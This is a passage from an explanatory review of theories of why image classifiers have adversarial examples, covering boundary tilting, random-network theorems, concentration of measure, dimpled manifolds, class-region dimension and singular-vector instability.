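Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection was that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST look different from those that fool deep networks. The one that fools a linear classifier is plainly visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbation for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, changed each value by only the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and looked like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST cannot explain the failures of deep networks. Their later experiments weaken this objection, because invisible noise could fool some of the linear classifiers they produced.

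### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin instead propose that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen even if it classifies every image correctly. For example, all the images might lie in a very thin horizontal band on a sheet of paper, with the two classes centred one unit to the left and one unit to the right of the middle. A vertical line through the middle separates the classes and is one unit from each centre.

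If we rotate the line about the middle point until it is almost horizontal, it still separates the classes, but it now runs just above one class and just below the other. A small vertical step takes an image across the line. The data varies little in that direction, so the step doesn't make the image look like the other class. In this two-dimensional picture, random noise would often take an image across the line too. But in a real image space, the vertical direction is one of thousands, so random noise moves an image very little along it.

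Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give the distance as a formula. For two equally large classes whose centres are a distance D apart, the average distance from the images to a flat boundary is

½ D cos θ,

where θ is the angle by which the boundary tilts away from the one midway between the two centres. With D = 2, the distance is 1 at no tilt, 0.5 at 60° and 0.09 at 85°. The tilt costs almost nothing in accuracy if the data are flat enough. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the original boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° brings it about six times closer to the data but changes the classification of only 0.2% of them.

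Tanay and Griffin argued that training finds such boundaries because of overfitting. They replaced 5% of each class of the black and white half-images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below a 2.5% error rate on new images. A regularised SVM ignored most of the noise images, and its boundary tilted by only about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM found a direction that happened to separate the noise images as well, which reduced its training error to zero but tilted its boundary by about 87°. It could then be fooled by barely visible, noise-like perturbations, much like the ones that fool GoogLeNet.

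The same pattern appeared on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to separate 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The tilt rose from about 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest, and test accuracy was best at a level in between. Below that level, the SVMs began to overfit, and their weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. The later work repeated this for every pair of digits and found that the strongest tilts depend on how hard the pair is to separate. For example, 7s and 9s are harder to separate than 0s and 1s.

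Simple regularisation does not always work. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, a common preparation step, the best regularised SVM had an error rate of only 1.2% but a tilt of about 85°. Rescaling stretches the data along the directions in which it varies least, so a weight penalty no longer discourages the classifier from using them. A deep network also transforms its inputs before classifying them, which may be why penalising its weights helps so little.

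Tanay and Griffin acknowledged that boundary tilting was only a hypothesis for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the hypothesis with the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt, which would explain why the gradients of robust networks look more like real image features.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a related result with a different cause for a small non-linear network. They assumed that the training data lie exactly in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions empty, and they trained only the first layer. Each training update is a combination of training images, so it cannot change the part of a neuron's weights that points into the empty dimensions. That part keeps its random starting value.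 At an image where k of the m hidden neurons are active, the part of the gradient in the empty dimensions has length at least √(kℓ/2md), with high probability. Overfitting plays no role. The remedy also differs. Starting from smaller random weights makes the network more robust, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks the leftover weights.

Real images come close to this assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and the remaining 2,800 or more account for only 5%. Their proof that a small perturbation changes the network's answer requires a stricter condition, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so no network with more than eight hidden neurons can meet this condition.

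### One gradient step fools a random network

The most rigorous support for the linear explanation comes from untrained networks. Even a linear function with random weights shows the effect. In the 784-pixel example, an image unrelated to the weights had a score of 1.4 and an L2 length of 14. The weight vector has length 2.8, so a step of length 1.4/2.8 = 0.5 along it brings the score to zero. In general, the necessary step is about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image. If pixel values are typically about 0.5, the step is also about 0.5, however many pixels the image has. This is also the usual L2 limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10.

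Daniely and Schacham proved that random ReLU networks behave similarly if each layer is much narrower than the one before, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their attack follows the gradient continuously. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that for two layers a single step is enough, without the narrowing. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the single-step result to deeper networks under these conditions:

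- The network is fully connected, with ReLU units, a fixed number ℓ of hidden layers and one output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class.
- Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(number of inputs to its layer).
- The smallest of the layer widths, counting the input, satisfies d_min ≥ c₁(log d_max)^c₂ log(1/δ), where d_max is the largest width and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

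For any fixed non-zero input x, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of weights, some step η along the gradient then reverses the sign of the output, and its relative size is at most

‖η∇f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ c₃ √(log(1/δ) / d).

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the depth. The proof shows that the output at x is probably at most a constant, that the gradient there is at least a constant, and that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x. The network is therefore almost a random linear function near x, and a short step along the gradient takes the output past zero.

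The theorem concerns networks as they become extremely wide, and its proof gives little information about practical sizes. The proof assumes that d_min ≥ (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) log(1/δ). For one hidden layer, a largest width of 3,072 and C = 1, the right-hand side is above 10²⁰⁰. The bound on the perturbation also grows exponentially with depth. However, Bubeck and colleagues observed the effect in experiments on random networks much smaller than the proof requires.

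Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the result cannot hold at every depth. Suppose the depth ℓ is at least d³ and all hidden layers have the same width k, with (ℓd)²⁰ ≤ k ≤ exp(√ℓ). Then, for large enough d, with probability at least 0.9, the outputs for any two inputs of length one differ by at most a fraction C√(log d / d) of their size. The network gives every input the same sign, so it has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier. For CIFAR-10, d³ is about 29 billion layers. They leave open how vulnerability changes between a fixed depth and this extreme.

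*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later removed the upper limit on width and allowed many kinds of unit besides ReLU. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image. A network can therefore meet this condition and still have strongly curved boundaries in other directions, such as those that universal perturbations use.

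All these theorems concern fully connected networks, while most image classifiers are convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but gives no efficient way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step finds them at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. The proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

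### What random weights show about trained networks

A random network has not been trained on any data, so its vulnerability cannot come from overfitting, noisy labels or anything else in a training set. The theorems therefore show that near-linearity and high dimension can be enough to make a network vulnerable, provided that its weights are unrelated to the image. They do not show that the vulnerability survives training, which relates the weights to the images. In the 784-pixel example, that relation raised the score from 1.4 towards 39.2. An untrained network's predictions are also arbitrary, so the attack changes a prediction without making a correct one wrong. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in the same way.

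*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) extends the argument to networks whose weights barely move during training. In this "lazy" regime, the weights of each of the m hidden neurons stay within a distance C₀/√m of their starting values. For any given input of length one, a single gradient step of size about 1/√d probably reverses the prediction of every two-layer ReLU network in that range. The result doesn't depend on the training method, so it would also apply to adversarial training if the weights stay within that distance.

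The width must lie between d^2.4 and C₄ exp(d^0.24). For CIFAR-10, the lower limit is about 230 million neurons and the upper limit, if C₄ is 1, is about 960. With that C₄, no width satisfies both limits until the network has around three million inputs. The experiments are more informative about realistic networks. The robust accuracy of trained two-layer networks fell sharply at perturbations of about 1/√d, as the theory predicts, and it rose when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values. So some of a lightly trained network's vulnerability does seem to come from its random starting weights.

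Trained networks differ from random ones in other ways. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, proved that in random and lazily trained two-layer networks, a flat boundary can separate the one-step perturbations made for one class from those made for the other. After adversarial training, or training with a large learning rate, the perturbations were no longer perfectly separable but were still much easier to classify than the images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks have much larger gradients on test images than on training images. They suggested that gradients away from the training data may return to something like their state before training. If so, the theorems about random networks would apply best to new images, which are the ones that matter in practice.

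Training can also make a network vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a robust function, but ordinary training doesn't select for one. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that when the training images are nearly perpendicular, gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network leads to a non-robust solution even when a robust one exists. Their result covers only attacks on the training images and requires fewer training images than input dimensions.

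In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions for data that form well-separated clusters. They showed that a two-layer network can classify the clusters correctly and resist perturbations of length up to the order of √d, about as large as the images. Gradient training instead reaches a network that classifies new images well, but much smaller perturbations can fool it. The perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so it works on many images and transfers between networks. The proof requires the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular and few compared with d, and pixel images of real objects are unlikely to meet these conditions. Under these conditions, longer training would not remove the vulnerability, because it comes from the solution that training converges to, not from remnants of the random initial weights.

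## Dimension: of the input, the data and the class region

In the linear account, high dimension lets small changes add up, but only in classifiers that are nearly linear. Other researchers argue that high dimension makes adversarial examples likely, or even unavoidable, for any classifier. They use "dimension" to mean different things. The table lists four quantities called "dimension", with their values for CIFAR-10.

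| Dimension of | What it measures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The input space | How many numbers make up an image | 3,072 |
| The data | In how many independent ways real images vary | About 10 to 20 within a class |
| The neighbourhood of an input | How fast the number of nearby data points grows with distance | Differs from input to input |
| The class region | How widely the inputs that a network confidently puts in one class spread out | About 3,060 without a defence, about 250 in the most robust networks |

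A theory about the dimension of the input, the data or the class region need not hold for the other two. Enlarging photographs raises the input dimension but barely affects the data dimension, and adversarial training lowers the dimension of the class region without changing the input or data dimension.

### Concentration of measure

Adding every point within 0.1 radians (about 640 km on the Earth) to the southern half of a globe gives a region that covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same step leaves out at most one seven-millionth of the surface. This effect is called concentration of measure. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one add up to 1, so each of the 3,072 coordinates is typically about 1/55 in size. Almost every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Any other set that covers half the sphere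 grows at least as much as a half-sphere when expanded by the same distance.

If a classifier's errors cover more than a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere must be close to an error. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so that its correct class cannot change. On the inner sphere, where two random points are usually about 1.41 apart, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. With fewer than 100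 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and one error in ten million gives 0.23. To keep errors 0.5 away on average, a classifier would need an error rate of about 3 in 10²⁹. The three network designs that Gilmer and colleagues trained all came close to the limit, so on this data set the choice of network hardly matters.

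The theorem links adversarial examples to ordinary errors but does not make those errors unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network classifies perfectly if the 500 coefficients that set the ellipsoid's shape all lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, more than half of the coefficients fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point along a single axis whose coefficient is outside the range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres.

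Test error explains much less about real images. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies as far as possible from the rest. They found one at an average distance of 6.59 by cutting off one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. A standard convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, but its errors were 1.3 away on average. A classifier could therefore make as many mistakes with those mistakes lying five times further from typical digits. A set cut off along a direction in which the digits vary little contained only 0.01% of them but was 0.084 away, as boundary tilting describes.

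### A bound that holds for perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They also replaced the sphere with the cube of all images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Their argument has three steps:

1. A classifier divides the cube into one region per class. At most one region can fill more than half the cube, so choose a class whose region does not.
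2. The rest of the cube then has at least half the volume. By concentration of measure, all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within an L2 distance ε of it.
3. An image of the chosen class is safe only inside that leftover fraction. If the probability density of the class is at most U everywhere, the chance that a random image of the class falls there is at most U times the leftover volume.

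With probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a typing error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

U is smallest, at 1, when a class is spread evenly over the cube. The bound is then about 85% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 99.3% at ε = 1. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but the cube gets larger as pixels are added. Two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart, so a step of length 1 is short by comparison. The L-infinity version is much weaker. At a budget of 8/255, the same formula gives 1 − 5.06, which is negative and therefore guarantees nothing.

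### Real classes fill almost none of the cube

A class spread evenly over the cube would be almost entirely noise. Real classes are far more localised, and U rises very fast as a class shrinks. If a class fills a cube with sides half as long, its density in 3,072 dimensions is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The bound then stays negative until ε reaches 26, more than the typical distance between two random points.

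To estimate the size of real classes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most and least. For vegetable-seed photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the sides of the box had a geometric mean of about 0.45. The bound could be positive only for perturbations that change a typical value by half its full range, while successful attacks changed a typical value by about 0.001 to 0.01.

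At 96 × 96 pixels, the mean side was about 0.05. Part of this further shrinkage may come from the method. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the team used flips, rotations, crops and other edits to produce at least 30,000 images per class. That is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 × 96 colour image, and with so few images the narrowest sides come out too short. The bound already guaranteed nothing at 32 × 32 pixels, where there were about ten images per dimension.

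*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Localisation does not guarantee a robust classifier, but one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. In an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions, a class confined to a small patch was easy to attack when the other class filled the rest of the sphere. Confining both classes made the classifier quite robust. Nobody has a practical way to check whether photographs meet the separation condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

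Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data matter more than the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b × b block, and proved that the smallest perturbation that can fool every classifier becomes exactly b times longer. The image's length grows by the same factor, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. The proof turns any classifier for small digits into one for large digits by averaging each block to a single pixel.

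Ordinary training did not find these better classifiers, and the networks it produced became much easier to fool as the digits grew. Adversarially trained networks did follow the theorem, withstanding twice the perturbation when the digits were twice as wide. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The dimensions are nearly equal, so something else must explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues point to the greater complexity of the photographs.

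### Changing only the resolution

Copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. They used three datasets, which were the seed photographs (VegSeed), photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30) and AI-generated images that the classifier had to trace to one of ten generators (ResynthDB). For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs, each without a defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. They then ran a gradient attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that fools each network, and recorded the mean squared error per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

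The table gives this error for the most robust network at each size. Multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root gives the L2 length.

| Data set | Error per value, 64 × 64 | Error per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000033 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

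Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. This holds for the change to each pixel, which becomes harder to see, but the total length of the perturbation increased in all three rows. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so the length increases whenever the error per value falls by less than a factor of 39. On Food-30, the length increased for all 16 combinations of network and defence. Results on ResynthDB were mixed. The length fell from 0.93 to 0.32 for an adversarially trained MobileNet, and also fell for most other versions of MobileNet and ResNet-50.

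If photographs behaved like Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, the error per value would stay constant and the length would grow 6.25-fold. If the gradient and the score kept the same size, as in the random networks of the linear account, the length would stay constant. On Food-30, where the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size, the length grew 2.6-fold. Larger images therefore made this network more vulnerable relative to image size, but less so than if the length had stayed constant.

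The experiment does not show whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open. Larger versions contain fine detail that the small ones lack, so a network can learn to rely on different features.

### Dimpled manifolds

Researchers often think of natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) argues that adversarial examples arise because training uses the directions that lead away from this surface into space without data.

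Images can be represented as points on a horizontal sheet, with cats scattered among pictures of guacamole. Shamir and colleagues propose that training produces a decision boundary that is a second, nearly horizontal sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the cats and the guacamole. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves until it almost coincides with the sheet of images. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow dents, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Every image ends up on the correct side, but a short vertical step is enough to move it across the boundary.

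Shallow dents are easier to learn than sharp bends, and they are enough if the network's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction. Adversarial examples are then also close to the images. A vertical step is perpendicular to the differences between real images, which would explain why the perturbation that turns a cat into guacamole looks like noise rather than guacamole. This resembles boundary tilting, except that the boundary follows a curved surface.

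The model also accounts for a surprising experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a new network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class it was designed to produce, and the network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the model, the original boundary passes a distance ε below each cat, and the attack moves the cat down by 2ε. The new network learns to classify the lowered cat as guacamole, so its boundary has to pass above the lowered cat. If the gap is ε, the new boundary coincides with the original one. Ilyas and colleagues themselves attribute the result to features in the images that predict the class well but that people do not notice. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible.

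Both phases are clearly visible in small networks trained on data from a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. The average distance from test images to the boundary dropped in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began.

Shamir and colleagues also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the classifier's answer. The part along the manifold had little effect but looked meaningful, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while those confined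 to the perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger ones.

These comparisons need a baseline because the manifold has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the input space, so even a random vector has 90% to 99% of its squared length off the manifold. An attacker restricted to the same number of random directions would also need a larger perturbation. The results support the model only if attacks along the manifold need an even larger one.

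Adversarial examples can also occur without empty directions. Gilmer and colleagues' attack stayed on the sphere that the data came from, and Salvatore and colleagues cite experiments in which David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold of real images. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer between networks as an open problem.

### Directions that training never touches

For two-layer networks and data in a flat subspace, Melamed and colleagues proved part of this picture. Their proof builds a perturbation from the random starting weights left over in the empty directions. They add up the leftovers of the neurons that lower the output, subtract those of the neurons that raise it, and scale the result. For an image x with a positive output N(x), this perturbation changes the answer with high probability, and its length is at most

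8√2 · N(x) · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ),

where m is the number of neurons, k is how many of the output-lowering neurons are active at x, d is the input dimension and ℓ is the number of empty dimensions. For a negative output, the roles and the sign are reversed. The image affects only the length and sign of the perturbation, so every image in the subspace has the same vulnerable direction. But the sign is opposite for the two classes, so a single fixed perturbation is guaranteed to work on only one of them.

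The constants are too large for the bound to be useful at realistic sizes. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, 2,856 of them empty, and a quarter of the neurons helping, it allows a perturbation 47 times the size of the output, while the diagonal of the whole cube is only 55. The theorem is still informative about growth, since the length of an image increases with √d but the bound does not if the proportions and the output stay fixed.

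The experiments are better evidence because they change the supposed cause. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on data confined to a subspace, including MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions, and made the first layer's starting weights smaller. Unrestricted attacks and attacks in directions outside the subspace then needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected, as we would expect if leftover weights were the cause.

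L2 regularisation also shrinks the leftovers, but slowly. For a network with CIFAR-10's dimensions, the theory gives a small gradient in the empty directions once the leftovers have shrunk 78-fold. If each training step reduces them by 0.01%, this takes about 44,000 steps.

The proof depends on the subspace being flat. On a curved manifold, images in different places vary in different directions, so there may be few directions that no training image affects. Melamed and colleagues state the curved case as an open problem.

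### The neighbourhood of an adversarial example

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of data points around a single point grows with distance from it. If the data are evenly spaced along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ.

In 2018, Xingjun Ma and colleagues used LID to detect adversarial examples. As Salvatore and colleagues describe it, the method separates ordinary images, which lie on the data manifold, from adversarial ones, which lie off it. To see why leaving the manifold raises LID, suppose the data points are one unit apart along a line and the test point is 10 units above one of them. Three data points lie within 10.05 units of the test point, and seven lie within 10.45. The number more than doubles when the radius grows by 4%, as we would expect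 in about 22 dimensions.

The high value in this example reflects the distance from the data. It does not count the directions in which an attack would work, and nothing in the example has 22 dimensions. Ma and colleagues' title refers to "adversarial subspaces", but a high LID is not evidence of a subspace in the linear-algebra sense.

The detector failed within months, and Shafahi and colleagues list it among several defences that Anish Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the decision boundary, even when the attacker did not try to evade it. High LID is therefore a side effect of some attacks, and a theory of adversarial examples does not have to predict it.

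### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs, natural or not, to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random noise, repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the class's probability, and stop once the probability passes 90%.

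Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If the samples have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give a ratio of only 1.2, because the second direction adds little variance.

| Network | Input dimension | Class region | Natural images of the class |
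|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

A second method, based on each sample's two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the undefended network's regions. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the region for a meaningless string of letters was about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

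Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to every class. They illustrate this with ellipsoids of different dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. As an ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The trend supports their argument, but the final distance is still about 7, four times the maximum L2 distance under the usual L-infinity budget.

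Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' results on targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, also fit the argument. For the most robust Food-30 networks, a targeted perturbation was on average only 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as an untargeted one.

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had class regions that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognisable. In one network, the recognisable samples showed a horse, a dog and a deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively.

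The correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Adversarial training pushes the regions of wrong classes away from the training images, which could make a network more robust and shrink its class regions without the smaller regions causing the robustness.

The sampling method could also produce some of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. In a fragile network, a tiny change gives noise a confident label, so the procedure stops almost where it started and the samples have nearly the same ratio as the noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which give the samples more structure in common. A network's fragility could therefore raise its measured dimension. The distance and the dimension also come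 from the same sampling procedure, so the two predictions are not independent tests.

The comparison to natural images also has a problem. A network's output changes continuously, so any input above the 90% threshold can move slightly in any direction and stay above it. Strictly, every class region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network, and the participation ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread. The set of all images that a person would call a cat also has full dimension, because people still recognise a cat after a faint change in any direction. The figure of 10 to 20 describes photographs of cats, which are only a small part of that set.

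One of the 18 networks is a partial counterexample. Its robust accuracy was 43%, but the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore be considerably robust while its class regions are still very high-dimensional. A direct test would be to lower the dimension of the regions by some method other than adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy improves.

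## The argument from closely spaced singular values in an image

The accounts so far place the cause of adversarial examples in the classifier, in the data as a whole or in the space that contains the data, whereas Ong, Ng and Kuo place it in the individual image. They objected that none of the other theories generalises across attacks. For instance, the linear account fits FGSM and shared curvature fits universal perturbations, but neither helps much with patches. An image's singular values don't depend on the attack, so an explanation based on them could in principle cover every attack.

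Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When two singular values of a matrix are close, a small change to the matrix can turn the matching singular vectors a long way.
2. The singular values of natural images decay slowly, so many of them are close.
3. The filters of a convolutional network approximate a subspace of the input, and this approximation inherits the instability.
4. Small perturbations can therefore change the network's activations, and its answer, greatly.

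In their words, the "closeness between singular values controls the sensitivity of subspace approximation by CNNs". Premise 1 is a theorem and premise 2 is a claim about photographs. Premise 3 presents most of the difficulty and is the only one that involves a network.

### How far a singular vector can turn

Davis and Kahan proved the theorem behind premise 1 in 1970, for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. As *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) recounts, Wedin later extended it to singular vectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply, because its gaps depend only on the original matrix. Let the matrix have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let ‖E‖ be the largest singular value of the change E. The angle θ by which the jth singular vector turns then satisfies

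sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²).

The denominator measures the gaps to the two neighbouring singular values, so closer neighbours permit a larger turn. If the matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, its eigenvalues are its singular values, and a simpler bound holds:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (the smaller of the two neighbouring gaps).

*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) notes that the classical bound is sharp, and that guaranteeing a small turn requires a gap about ten times as large as ‖E‖. The singular values are much more stable, since none moves by more than ‖E‖, however close together they are.

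A small change to a matrix can turn its singular vectors further when the singular values are closer together. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the two axes. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 turns these vectors by an angle θ for which tan 2θ = 0.02/(a − b).

| Original matrix | Gap | Limit from the simpler bound | Actual turn | L2 length of the change |
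|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1.01, 1) | 0.01 | None | 31.7° | 0.014 |
| diag(2, 1) | 1 | 1.15° | 0.57° | 0.014 |

For the first matrix, the bound is sin θ ≤ 2, which rules out no angle. The classical version, whose denominator uses both old and new eigenvalues, limits the turn to 38°. These bounds are upper limits, so a large turn is possible but not guaranteed when singular values are close. For example, adding 0.01 to the top left entry of either matrix does not turn the vectors.

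### Are the singular values of photographs close?

Ong and colleagues say that the singular values of real images decay slowly. In the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the singular values of a photograph's three colour channels fall so fast that they are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and image compression by SVD relies on this fast decay. The two descriptions are compatible because Ong and colleagues measured the decay between the 5th and 25th largest values. If the kth largest singular value is proportional to 1/k, for example, the second is half the first, but the 26th is 96% of the 25th.

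A power law of this kind seems roughly right for images. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) fitted power-law and exponential curves to the spectra of image patches, and the exponential had 2.4 to 20 times the error. Those spectra come from the covariance of many patches, so they are only indirect evidence about the matrix of a single photograph.

A rough estimate of the gaps can be made for a CIFAR-10 colour channel with an average brightness of 0.5, whose largest singular value is at least 16. Suppose it is exactly 16 and the others follow 16/k. A perturbation that moves every value randomly up or down by 8/255 has a largest singular value of about 0.35. The first gap is 8, more than twenty times that, so the leading singular vector stays near its old direction. From the seventh singular value onwards, every gap to the next one is smaller than 0.35, and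 the theorem no longer guarantees this for the corresponding vectors. On these assumptions, premise 2 holds for most of the singular vectors, but they are the weak ones, and their components together account for about 8% of the channel's sum of squared pixel values.

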